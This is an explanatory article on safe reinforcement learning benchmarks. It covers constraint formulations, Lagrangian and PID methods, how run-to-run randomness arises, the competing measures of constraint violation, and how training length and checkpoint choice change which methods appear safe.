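# Choosing when to stop training and which results to report in safety benchmarks with random outcomes

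## What a safety benchmark measures and where chance enters

A safety benchmark is a set of tasks on which researchers train AI systems and then measure how well each system performs the task and how often or how badly it breaks a stated constraint. Most of the benchmarks discussed here belong to safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error while keeping some kind of harm below a limit. Because trial and error involves chance, training the same method twice on the same task usually produces two different systems, and one may respect the constraint while the other does not. The figure a paper reports for a method therefore depends on the method, on chance in the particular training runs, and on choices about how long to train, which saved version to test and how to average the results.

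### One task and its constraint

In the Goal task of Safety Gym, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2019, a simulated robot has to reach a marked goal in a flat arena. Each time it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else. Circular hazard zones on the ground do not block the robot, so the shortest path to a goal can lead through them.

At every time step the robot receives a reward, which is larger when it moves towards the goal or reaches it. It also receives a cost, which is 1 if the robot is doing something unsafe, such as standing in a hazard zone, and 0 otherwise. An episode is one attempt at the task and lasts 1,000 steps in Safety Gym. The simulator then draws a new random layout and the robot starts again. Training changes the policy, which is the rule, in practice a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into probabilities for its next action.

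Reward and cost conflict. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) traced two policies through one episode of a similar task. The first, trained with a method that ignores cost, reached 33 goals by going straight through the hazards. The second, trained with a method that switches to reducing cost whenever the estimated cost exceeds the limit, went around most of the hazards and still reached 31 goals.

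To turn this trade-off into a problem with a definite answer, researchers add up the cost over an episode. The total is the episodic cost, C, and its expected value under a policy π is J_C(π). The expected total reward is J_R(π). The experimenter sets a cost limit, d, and the task becomes:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) calls this the standard formulation of the field. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that acts step by step, and the constrained version adds costs and their limits. For Safety Gym, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) sets the cost limit d at 25. With 1,000-step episodes, that lets the robot spend up to 2.5% of its time in unsafe states on average.

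The limit applies to the average over episodes. A policy that spends 25 steps in hazards in every episode meets it exactly, and so does one that spends 250 steps there in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine. This is one reason why several competing measures of violation exist. J_C is also an expectation, which experimenters cannot observe directly. They estimate it from a finite number of episodes, so the estimate has some error.

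That error matters more for safety than it would for reward alone, because benchmarks apply a strict cutoff at the cost limit. Ray and colleagues rank every policy that exceeds the limit below every policy that respects it. Tomilin and colleagues credit a method with a win on a task only if it has the highest reward among the methods whose cost is under 25. A method with a measured cost of 26 therefore loses to one with a measured cost of 24, however much more reward it earns, even though they differ by only two steps in a thousand. Many methods try to use up the permitted cost in exchange for reward, so their results can easily fall close to the limit. For averages over many tasks, Ray and colleagues relax the rule and accept a violation "within noise of zero", but they don't specify how large the noise is.

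### Three families of method

Unconstrained methods, such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), raise the reward and ignore the cost. Benchmarks include them as a reference for how much reward a task offers and how much cost comes with it.

A Lagrangian method trains the policy to maximise J_R − λJ_C, the reward minus the cost weighted by a multiplier λ. After each round of training, the method updates the weight by the rule λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)), where α is a small step size and d is the cost limit. The weight therefore rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Because the weight responds to the cost with a delay, the cost tends to overshoot and oscillate during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) set out to dampen this effect in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

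*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method of the same name (CPO), which recalculates the trade-off between reward and cost at every update. CPO picks the small change to the policy with the largest predicted gain in reward, considering only changes whose predicted cost stays within the limit. If no such change exists, it takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost. The predictions are approximations, so a CPO policy can still exceed the limit.

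Comparisons of these families have given different results depending on who ran them and in which environments. In their 2017 experiments, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected. Two years later, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, found the reverse on Safety Gym. Averaged over its 18 constrained environments, CPO exceeded the cost limit by 59% as much as unconstrained PPO did, while PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier exceeded it by less than 3% as much. The Lagrangian version, however, kept only 24% of PPO's reward, while CPO kept 78%. Ray and colleagues inferred that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. But they had also left out a learned predictor of failures that the 2017 version used, tuned each class of method by hand, and trained three times per environment, where the earlier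 paper had trained five or ten times. The two papers alone don't show how much each of these differences contributed.

### The benchmarks

Safety Gym combines three robots, three tasks and two difficulty levels that include hazards. OpenAI published it with starter code for four basic algorithms, but that code was never updated and depended on a version of TensorFlow that is no longer in use. In 2023 a group at Peking University produced replacements. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the environments and added SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) added a larger library, with dozens of algorithms on a common code base. In 2026 researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology released CRAX, which has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. It runs the simulation on a graphics processor (GPU) and reached 25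 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium in its developers' tests, which makes many long training runs practical. Most of the tasks CRAX inherited were also made harder, and its scores are generally not comparable with those on the older suites.

### Four sources of chance

A run is one complete training of one method on one task. Each run starts from a training seed, a number that fixes the program's sequence of pseudo-random draws. Those draws determine the initial weights of the neural network, the exploratory actions and, in many methods, the order in which the program reuses stored experience.

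The layout of each episode is a second source of chance. A policy can meet an easy arena or a crowded one, in training or in testing. The third source is the policy's own actions. The network outputs probabilities, so the same policy can take different paths through the same layout. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares the variation among trained systems to nature and nurture. Some of it comes from the initial weights and some from the data each system happens to see. The two interact because a learning system generates its own data, so a small early difference changes what it sees afterwards.

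Software and hardware are a fourth source of chance. A GPU may add numbers in a different order each time, and because computers round, a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) notes that in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs thousands of environments in parallel, a change in the last digits can grow until two runs from the same seed diverge. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for setting every seed and forcing deterministic operations, but warns that the deterministic setting may not cover every operation.

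Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured several of these sources separately. They built a fully deterministic version of deep Q-learning, an early method for playing Atari games, and trained it on Breakout for 20 million steps. They then restored one source of chance at a time and trained five networks with each. They tested every network on 100 episodes.

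| What differed between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0.0 | 0% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Random events in the game | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |
| Order of reused experience | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |

Rounding differences alone produced a spread of 12%, and the experiment shows that each source of randomness can affect results on its own. With five networks per row, however, the order of the sources is uncertain. The one difference in spread highlighted for the final networks, between initial weights and GPU arithmetic, was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The experiment also used game scores and included no measure of safety.

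### Why more test episodes do not cure it

In every row of that experiment's results except the one with random events in the game, the networks played from the same 100 starting positions and always took the action they rated highest. The test therefore added no randomness, and the spread in scores came from training. A longer test would have measured each of the five networks more precisely, but it would not have reduced the differences between them.

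A short formula separates the two kinds of error. Suppose an experimenter makes K runs and tests each resulting policy on n episodes. Let B be the standard deviation of the true J_C from run to run, and W the standard deviation of the episodic cost from episode to episode under one policy. If runs and episodes are independent, the standard error of the overall average is

√(B²/K + W²/(K × n))

More test episodes shrink only the second term. Suppose B = 10 and W = 40. One run with 100 test episodes gives a standard error of 10.8. Raising the number of episodes to 10,000 lowers it to 10.0, and adding more cannot bring it below 10. Five runs with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 4.8 with a twentieth as many test episodes. Test episodes average out the luck of layouts and actions during the test. The luck of the seed, of the layouts and actions met during training, and of the arithmetic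 is already fixed in the network's weights when testing begins, so only more runs can average it out.

The variation between training runs can be large, and results may not cluster around the average. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO 100 times with identical settings on each of 59 control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the runs failed while the rest learned the task, so the average falls between two groups of outcomes. They measured only reward. If cost behaves similarly, a method could satisfy the limit on average while a sizeable minority of its runs exceed it by a wide margin.

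### The decisions an experimenter makes

During a run, the program saves copies of the policy at intervals. Such a copy is a checkpoint, and it lets the experimenter test the policy as it stood at that moment. Between the first line of code and the table in the paper, somebody has to settle the following:

- Measure: which summary of the cost counts as the violation.
- Training budget: how many steps each run gets, from 10 million for the simpler robots in Safety Gym to 500 million in CRAX.
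- Checkpoint: whether the last policy, the best one or some other stands for the run.
- Smoothing window: over how many episodes or training steps to average a reported value.
- Evaluation: how many fresh episodes to test on, and whether the policy still acts at random in them.
- Seeds: how many runs to make, three in the original Safety Gym experiments and ten in most of those for CRAX.
- Comparison: how to combine runs and tasks, and what difference is enough to call one method better.

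Safety training for language models involves the same decisions. The policy is the model, an episode is typically one response to a prompt, and the cost is a score for harmful content. Recent work on training models to reason, which uses closely related methods, shows some of the problems. *DyJR* (2026) tested a checkpoint every 80 training steps on the same six benchmarks that it reports, with three runs per method. The last checkpoint was the best in every run it compared, but the paper warns that choosing checkpoints by benchmark score can inflate results in general. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition as 54.17%, with a standard deviation of 6.40 points across four rounds of testing, not across independent training runs.

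## Choosing which measure of constraint violation to report

A training run produces a long record of costs, which a paper usually reduces to one or two numbers. The experimenter can count only the costs of the final policy, or those of every policy the method tried along the way. The experimenter also decides whether low cost at one moment may make up for high cost at another. Five measures cover the main combinations:

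| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episodic cost of the final policy | J_C(π_final) | Does the trained policy respect the limit on average? |
| Violation rate | Pr(C > d) | In what share of episodes does the cost exceed the limit? |
| Normalised violation | max(0, J_C − d) / max(ε, J_ref − d) | How far above the limit is the policy, compared with a method that ignores cost? |
| Cost rate | ρ = total cost in training / total training steps | How much unsafe behaviour occurred per step of training? |
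| Cumulative violation | (1 / (d × T)) × ∫ max(0, J_C(t) − d) dt | How far above the limit was the cost, on average over training? |

Here J_ref is the final cost of a reference agent, usually unconstrained PPO, on the same task, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. T is the length of training, and J_C(t) is the expected episodic cost of the policy after t steps.

### Measures of the final policy

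Standard evaluations report the mean episodic cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that keeping this mean within the limit does not guarantee that every episode stays within it. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25. A policy that incurs a cost of 26 in every episode fails on the mean and has a violation rate of 100%, compared with 10% for the first policy, yet it exceeds the limit by only 1 each time.

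A simple identity connects how often a policy exceeds the limit with how far:

E[max(0, C − d)] = Pr(C > d) × E[C − d | C > d]

The left side is the average excess per episode. It is 0.10 × 75 = 7.5 for the first policy and 1 for the second, so this measure ranks the two policies in the opposite order from the mean and the violation rate. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) examine both how often each method they test goes over its budget and by how much.

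*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the last factor of the identity separately, as the violation magnitude. Readers need the violation rate to interpret it, because the magnitude can rise when a policy improves. Suppose a policy exceeds the limit by 1 in nine episodes and by 50 in one other episode, which gives a magnitude of 5.9. A better policy that avoids the nine small violations has a magnitude of 50.

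The term "violation rate" is also ambiguous. It can refer to test episodes of the final policy, but the ADRC paper divides by all training episodes. *CSPO* (2026) leaves out the first 30% of training and counts the epochs (rounds of data collection and updating) whose average cost exceeds the limit. If every epoch consisted of episodes like those in Tetteh and Fleming's example, one episode in ten would break the limit, but the violation frequency as defined in *CSPO* would be zero.

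Tetteh and Fleming measure the worst episodes directly with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of a fixed share of episodes, such as the worst tenth. With 100 test episodes, that is the average of the ten highest costs. They tested five methods on PointGoal1, the Goal task with the simplest robot at the first level with hazards. CPO had a mean cost of 19, against 47 for TRPO with a Lagrangian multiplier, so only CPO met the limit of 25. But CPO had the higher average cost in the worst tenth of episodes, 139 against 110 for the Lagrangian method. These two averages are uncertain, because each method had only three runs and the worst tenth of a run is only ten episodes. Both are several times the limit, though, and none of the nine combinations of method and task in the study kept the average cost of the worst tenth within it.

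Ray and colleagues introduced normalised violation to average results over tasks in which careless behaviour has very different costs. They took the reference cost J_ref from the last five epochs of unconstrained PPO. Dividing by PPO's excess over the limit makes the result sensitive to J_ref. Suppose a method ends with a cost of 35, which is 10 above the limit. If PPO ends at 125, the normalised violation is 10/100 = 0.1. If PPO ends at 30, it is 10/5 = 2. Tasks where PPO barely exceeds the limit can therefore dominate an average. The denominator is also least certain on these tasks, because PPO's own cost varies from run to run. In CRAX, PPO ended at 20.2 on the easiest level of Humanoid Height, which is below the limit. There the formula would divide by ε, which Ray and colleagues set to one millionth, so a method one unit over the limit would score a million.

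The measured violation also depends on whether costs are averaged across runs before or after they are compared with the limit. Two runs with final costs of 15 and 35 have an average cost of 25, which is exactly the limit. Normalised violation sets negative differences to zero in each run before averaging, so the same two runs have an average excess of 5. A paper that reports "mean violation" should make clear which order it used.

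### The Safety Gym protocol

If a robot learns in a simulator and only the finished policy is used outside it, accidents during training harm nobody. But Ray and colleagues expected more systems to learn in the real world, where such accidents can do harm, and they designed Safety Gym with that in mind. Their protocol therefore includes three measures: the average episodic return (the total reward of an episode), the average episodic cost, and the cost rate over the whole of training.

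Safety Gym's strict cutoff at the cost limit ranks a safe run above an unsafe one. A second rule compares runs that both satisfy the constraint and trained for the same number of steps. One run dominates another if it is at least as good on both return and cost rate and strictly better on one of them. This rule leaves many pairs unranked. Averaged over Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments and scaled so that PPO scores 1, TRPO with a Lagrangian multiplier had a return of 0.331 and a cost rate of 0.265, while PPO with a multiplier had a return of 0.24 and a cost rate of 0.245. If both count as satisfying the constraint, neither dominates, because TRPO had the higher return and PPO had the lower cost rate.

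Ray and colleagues call their choice of cost rate "potentially controversial" but give several reasons for it. A lower rate directly means fewer unsafe events. Dividing by the number of steps also makes runs of different lengths comparable, which a total would not. They also argue that equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of danger, so a measure should count all of the cost and not just the part above a limit. Finally, the rate is easy to compare with the constraint. Multiplying it by the episode length gives the average cost of a training episode, so with 1,000-step episodes and d = 25, a run meets the constraint if its cost rate is at most 0.025.

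They also acknowledge that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a clearly preferable steady run, and that a much longer run can "average away" early bad behaviour.

A numerical example shows the second weakness. Suppose a method incurs a cost of 0.10 per step for its first 5 million steps and 0.02 per step after that. With 1,000-step episodes, its cost per episode is 100 at first and 20 later, against a limit of 25.

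| Training steps | Average cost per episode over all of training | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 1.5 |
| 50 million | 28 | 0.3 |
| 100 million | 24 | 0.15 |

The run fails at 10 million and 50 million steps, starts passing at 80 million, and still passes at 100 million. The policy doesn't change after the first 5 million steps, and the early accidents still happened, so the run passes only because the experimenter let it continue. The dominance rule prevents this by requiring equal training lengths, but the simple test of whether the average training episode met the limit does not.

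Cumulative violation shrinks too, because it is also an average over training, but it can't reach zero because later episodes don't subtract from the early excess. The undivided sum stays at 375,000 units of excess cost (5,000 episodes at 75 above the limit) at any training length. The frequency that *CSPO* uses changes more abruptly. With a budget of 10 million steps, it excludes the first 3 million, and 29% of the remaining epochs are violations. Once the budget passes about 16.7 million steps, the entire bad phase falls within the excluded 30% and the frequency drops to zero.

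### Whether low cost may cancel high cost

Oscillation is a problem for the cost rate because costs below the limit offset costs above it. Theorists who study learning in constrained Markov decision processes have a precise account of this. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, define two totals over K episodes of learning, in which the method uses policy π_k in episode k. For a single constraint they are:

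signed total = Σ (J_C(π_k) − d)

positive total = Σ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d)

The signed total allows "error cancellations". Suppose the cost limit is 25 and a method alternates between a policy with an expected cost of 50 and one with a cost of 0. The signed total is zero after every second episode, and the cost rate equals the permitted value. The positive total, however, grows by 25 with each pair of episodes, and cumulative violation is 0.5. A low positive total guarantees a low signed total, but not the reverse.

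*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an autonomous vehicle or a drone to explain why the difference matters. If it crashes into a wall, moving with excessive care in the next episode does not help. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) makes the same point about automated anaesthesia, where even a few severe violations can do irreversible harm.

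The distinction matters especially for Lagrangian methods, because their swings around the limit cancel on average. In 2020 Efroni and colleagues bounded the positive total for methods based on linear programming, but only the signed total for Lagrangian ones. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proved the first bound on the positive total for a Lagrangian method, though the method needs heavy computation. The 2024 paper proved such a bound for the kind that updates policy and multiplier together, which needs less computation. Its total grows in proportion to K^0.93, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average violation per episode tends to zero, but very slowly. Zuo and colleagues reduced the total to a near-constant amount, so their method nearly stops adding violations however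 long it runs. All of these results apply to problems small enough to list every state in a table, and they don't carry over automatically to neural networks.

An experiment in the 2024 paper shows that which method looks better can depend on which total is reported. Müller and colleagues generated a random problem with five states and five actions, then compared a standard Lagrangian method with a version that has added terms to dampen the swings. Over five runs, the standard method did better by the signed total, but the dampened version did better by the positive total. The standard method's policies kept crossing the limit throughout the experiment.

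Both totals use the expected cost of each policy. A policy whose episodes cost 0 and 50 with equal probability has J_C = 25 and adds nothing to the positive total, although half its episodes are far over the limit. Setting negative differences to zero for each policy keeps policies from offsetting each other, but episodes of the same policy still can. To prevent that as well, an experimenter has to compute max(0, C − d) for each episode and then average.

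There are two reasons to keep reporting the cost rate. The first is that it includes cost below the limit, which cumulative violation ignores. With a limit of 25, a method whose cost stays at 2 throughout training causes a twelfth as many unsafe steps as one that stays at 24, but both have a cumulative violation of zero. This difference is unimportant if the limit marks an acceptable amount of harm, but if somebody picked 25 as a convenient number for a benchmark, it is hard to justify ignoring everything below it. Ray and colleagues are not entirely consistent on this point. They argue for constraints because beyond some point lower cost no longer makes a system "meaningfully or usefully safer", but they argue for cost rate because every unit of cost counts.

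The second reason is that random error in the cost estimates inflates cumulative violation. Suppose a method's true cost equals the limit throughout training, and the experimenter estimates it at regular intervals with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 4. The errors mostly cancel in a plain average, but cumulative violation counts only the upward ones. These add about 1.6 per estimate on average, or 6% of the limit, even though the method never broke the constraint. The inflation is larger when each estimate uses fewer episodes. Small differences in cumulative violation between methods that operate close to the limit are therefore weak evidence, particularly if their developers used different numbers of episodes per estimate.

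A paper on learning in the real world should report both measures and the training length, because the two measures fail in different ways.

### What CRAX found during training

Tomilin and colleagues pair cumulative violation with a measure of how quickly a method learns. Reward efficiency is the area under the reward curve, divided by the length of training and by R*, the best final reward on the task:

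reward efficiency = (1 / (R* × T)) × ∫ J_R(t) dt

A method scores close to 1 if it reaches a good policy early and lower if it reaches one only at the end. R* comes from the constrained methods in the comparison, so adding a stronger one would lower the other methods' scores.

They computed both measures for four methods on the easiest level of the eight tasks, with ten runs each. PPO with a multiplier and its PID variant, which is meant to reduce overshoot, are both Lagrangian methods. P3O raises a penalty on cost step by step while the policy violates the constraint. FOCOPS restricts each policy update to keep the expected cost within the limit.

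P3O had the highest mean efficiency, 0.59, against 0.51 for the plain Lagrangian method and 0.48 for the PID variant, though FOCOPS was the most efficient on three tasks. According to Tomilin and colleagues, P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on seven of the eight tasks, all except Point Circle. On two of those seven, Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, no method ever exceeded the limit, so all the methods tied at zero. P3O therefore violated the constraint most on five tasks. It also has the most wins in CRAX's table of final results, 8 out of 24 combinations of task and level, so a reader who sees only that table would choose the method with the worst record of violations during training.

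Humanoid Velocity, where a two-legged robot has to run without breaking a speed limit, shows how much a final result can leave out. All four methods finished under the limit of 25, with costs between 3.1 and 19.3. Yet all except FOCOPS had exceeded it earlier, and P3O's average excess over the whole of training was more than 25. FOCOPS deserves little credit for its clean record, because it barely learned the task. Its final reward was 228, while the other three earned between 1,626 and 2,443. A low violation score can simply mean that a policy does very little, so it needs the reward next to it. (Three of the benchmark's other methods, including unconstrained PPO, ended above the limit on this task.)

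The two Lagrangian methods reached similar mean efficiencies, but the PID variant had lower cumulative violation, as its designers intended, on every task where either method exceeded the limit.

### Measures of severity

All the measures so far treat a costly step the same wherever it falls, so ten separate steps over the edge of a hazard zone count as much as ten steps in a row through its middle. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that long unbroken violations are more dangerous, and propose measuring expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken stretch of costly steps by the episode's length. They then take the largest value in each round of data collection and average these values over rounds. Their tables give the result for each third of training, using only the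 worst tenth of the rounds.

On a task where a robot circles inside a boundary, TRPO with a Lagrangian multiplier had a cost rate of 0.17, and SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian method that reuses stored experience, had 0.33. The order reversed under EMCC, with the TRPO method at 0.58 and SAC-Lag at 0.21 in the last third of training. Part of this gap may come from how EMCC is calculated. The TRPO method collected 20 episodes per round and SAC-Lag only one, and the largest of 20 values tends to be higher than a single value.

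That objection does not apply to another of their comparisons. On the hardest level of a small two-dimensional task, CPO had a cost rate of 0.11, as did WCSAC, a method that constrains the worst episodes. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, even though CPO collected ten episodes per round and WCSAC collected one. Eckel and colleagues trained each method only three times, so the exact values are uncertain.

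A low EMCC does not prove safety either. On an easier level of the same task, TRPO had the lowest EMCC of the five methods in the last third of training. But it had learned to take the shortest path through the forbidden region, and its final cost was 9.39, above the limit of 5.

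## Setting the length of training

After choosing a measure, an experimenter must decide how long each run should last. Reward tends to rise and then level off, so stopping a little early usually loses only a little of it. But the cost of a constrained method often moves above and below the limit. Because benchmarks apply a strict cutoff at the limit, a run that passes now may fail a few updates later with almost the same reward.

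*Learning When to Act* (2026) shows how much violation rates can differ between two points in training. On a pendulum task, a Lagrangian version of deep Q-learning had a violation rate of 8% at its best checkpoint and 43% at the end of training. On a quadrotor task, the rate rose from 35% to 59%. Part of the gap comes from picking the best checkpoint after the fact, which is a separate problem. The final pendulum rate also had a standard deviation of 49 percentage points across runs. This is close to the largest possible for a percentage, so some runs must have ended with violation rates near 0% and others near 100%.

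### Why the cost swings

The swings come from the delay in the multiplier update of Lagrangian methods,

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is the step size. The rule adds up past excesses, which control engineers call integral control. The weight is therefore largest just when the cost has come back down to the limit, so the cost keeps falling. By the time it climbs back to the limit, the weight is too small to stop it.

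A simplified linear model gives the length of this cycle. It is an illustration, not a description of any real run. Let x = J_C − d be the excess cost and λ* the weight at which the cost stays constant, and suppose that with each update they change at the rates

x′ = −a(λ − λ*)

λ′ = ηx

Here a measures how strongly the cost responds to the weight. Together the equations give x″ = −aηx, a steady oscillation with period 2π/√(aη). With an invented value of a = 2 and a step size of η = 0.035, the period is about 24 updates. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used this step size and 20,000 environment steps per epoch. With one multiplier update per epoch, a cycle would take about 475,000 steps.

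Suppose the cost peaks at 40 and the limit is 25. In the model, the cost falls to 25 after 6 updates and to 10 after 12, and is back at 40 after 24. If training stops at a random moment, the cost has an even chance of being above the limit.

The oscillation never dies out in this model, but real training usually has some damping. Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which the curvature of the objective and the constraint can damp the oscillation until it settles on a solution that satisfies the constraint. The model also leaves out noise in the cost estimates, the lower limit of zero on λ, and the upward pressure on cost as the policy gets better at earning reward. Even so, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym environments. In one example the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as in the model.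 *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this delay as a cause of alternation between constraint violations and excessive caution.

A cost limit of zero removes the cycle but makes the result depend on training length in a different way. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that the multiplier can then only increase, because the cost can never fall below zero. The method therefore penalises any remaining cost more heavily as training continues, and the result depends strongly on the initial weight.

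### Damping the swing

Stooke and colleagues replaced the update with PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, a standard technique in engineering:

λ = max(0, K_P x + K_I I + K_D D)

I is the running sum of past excesses, with a floor of zero. D is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the plain Lagrangian method, with K_I as its step size.

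The proportional term, K_P x, responds to the current excess immediately. In the linear model it changes the second equation to λ′ = ηx + K_P x′, so the excess now follows

x″ + aK_P x′ + aηx = 0

The proportional term damps the oscillations. With the same a and η as before, K_P = 0.05 makes each peak about 30% as high as the previous one. If K_P is above about 0.26, the cost approaches the limit without oscillating. The derivative term reacts while the cost is still rising towards the limit, and in an experiment with a four-legged robot it removed the remaining overshoot.

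A larger step size also shortens the cycle. In the model, raising η a hundredfold cuts the period to a tenth, and Stooke and colleagues saw both the period and the height of the swings shrink as they raised K_I. But at K_I = 0.1, the weight jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Adding proportional control to a moderate K_I damped most of the swings and kept the reward high. In their sensitivity study, it also lowered the sum of violations over training, averaged over four runs, on all four tasks for every K_I below 0.1.

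*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* goes further by using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which continuously estimates and corrects for everything that affects the cost apart from the multiplier, such as noise and changes in the policy. On a task in which a simulated racing car drives to goals, PPO's violation rate during training was 81% with the plain multiplier, 72% with PID and 47% with ADRC. The standard deviations were 19 to 25 points, so the 9-point difference between the plain multiplier and PID is well within the spread between runs. With TRPO, the rates were 64%, 49% and 34%.

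Other comparisons found less benefit from PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between a PID method and TRPO with a plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On its Car Goal task, the PID method had a lower mean cost during training (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64). Spoor and colleagues compared plain and PID updates on eight tasks with two cost limits each, and neither was consistently better. But they tested only one PID setting, with K_P = 0.0001, whereas Stooke and colleagues used 0.25 and 1. In the linear model, a value this small provides almost no friction, so the result is weak evidence against well-tuned PID control. It does show that using PID control doesn't guarantee that the cost will have settled by the end of a run.

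### The budgets in use

Training budgets on related tasks differ by a factor of 250. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) trained robots from camera images and used one of the shorter budgets.

| Study | Tasks | Steps per run | Reason stated with the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomilin and colleagues, check against Safety-Gymnasium | Ant Velocity | 2 million | None |
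| As and colleagues | Three Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles | 5 million | None |
| Wagner and colleagues | Hardest level of navigation tasks, two velocity tasks | 20 million | None |
| Spoor and colleagues | First level of navigation tasks, four velocity tasks | 35 million | None |
| Stooke and colleagues, one example | Four-legged robot pressing buttons | Over 40 million | None |
| Tomilin and colleagues, main experiments | Eight CRAX tasks | 500 million | Fast simulation allows longer runs on harder tasks |

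Training on the Goal task with the simplest robot lasts 5, 20, 35 or 500 million steps, depending on the paper. The papers use versions of the task that differ in difficulty and in what the robot senses, so equal training lengths would not make them equivalent. But a method that needs 30 million steps to bring its cost within the limit could count as unsafe in one paper and safe in another.

Computing time probably explains part of the range. Spoor and colleagues' 2,480 runs took about 23 core-hours each (hours on one processor core), or about 57,000 in total. At the same speed, 500 million steps per run would have brought the total to more than 800,000 core-hours. In CRAX, a 500-million-step run of PPO took 13 minutes on one GPU.

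The number of steps is also a poor measure of how far a Lagrangian method has got in its cycle. With the linear model's settings, 2 million steps cover about four cycles and 35 million cover 74. With a step size of 0.0001, a cycle would last 444 updates, and 35 million steps would cover only four cycles.

### Methods that gain from a short budget

A short budget favours methods that learn quickly or begin cautiously. CERL, the method proposed by As and colleagues, does both. It learns several models of how the environment behaves and evaluates each candidate policy using the model that predicts the highest cost. It then improves the policy with an optimiser designed to keep a distance from the limit.

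According to As and colleagues, CERL stayed within the limit throughout training. The other two methods, CPO and LAMBDA (an earlier method that also learns models of the environment), needed roughly 1.5 million steps to satisfy the constraint. With a budget of 1 million steps, CERL would have been the only method to pass, and the strict cutoff would have ranked it first whatever its reward. At the actual budget of 5 million steps, LAMBDA had slightly overtaken CERL on the Goal task.

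CPO was still behind both at that point. It learns without a model of the environment and generally needs more experience, and even the simpler robots in the original Safety Gym experiments trained for 10 million steps. The comparison shows that CPO learns more slowly, but not what results it would have reached with more training. However, CERL's early safety is an advantage if training takes place in the real world.

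Some methods deliberately start training with a looser safety constraint. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that a strict constraint at the start can trap a robot in a poor solution, such as a long detour around obstacles. Their method, ESB-CPO, adds an allowance to CPO's constraint that applies to unsafe states and shrinks towards zero as training proceeds.

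In an experiment with a simulated drone that flies in circles, ESB-CPO's early rewards and costs were close to those of unconstrained TRPO. The cost then gradually fell to the limit. If training had stopped early, the method would have appeared unsafe, but by the end of the full run it met the limit and earned more reward than most of its rivals. On some tasks the final cost only came very close to the limit, so even the full runs left it unclear whether the method would meet the limit on those tasks.

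The ADRC method also loosens the limit at first. It steers the cost along a target path that starts at the current cost and approaches the limit d smoothly. If the cost starts at J_0 and is not yet changing, the target after t updates is

r(t) = d + (J_0 − d)(1 + ct)e^(−ct)

where c sets the speed of tightening. With J_0 = 100, d = 25 and c = 0.1, the target is still 80 after 10 updates and has fallen to 28 after 50.

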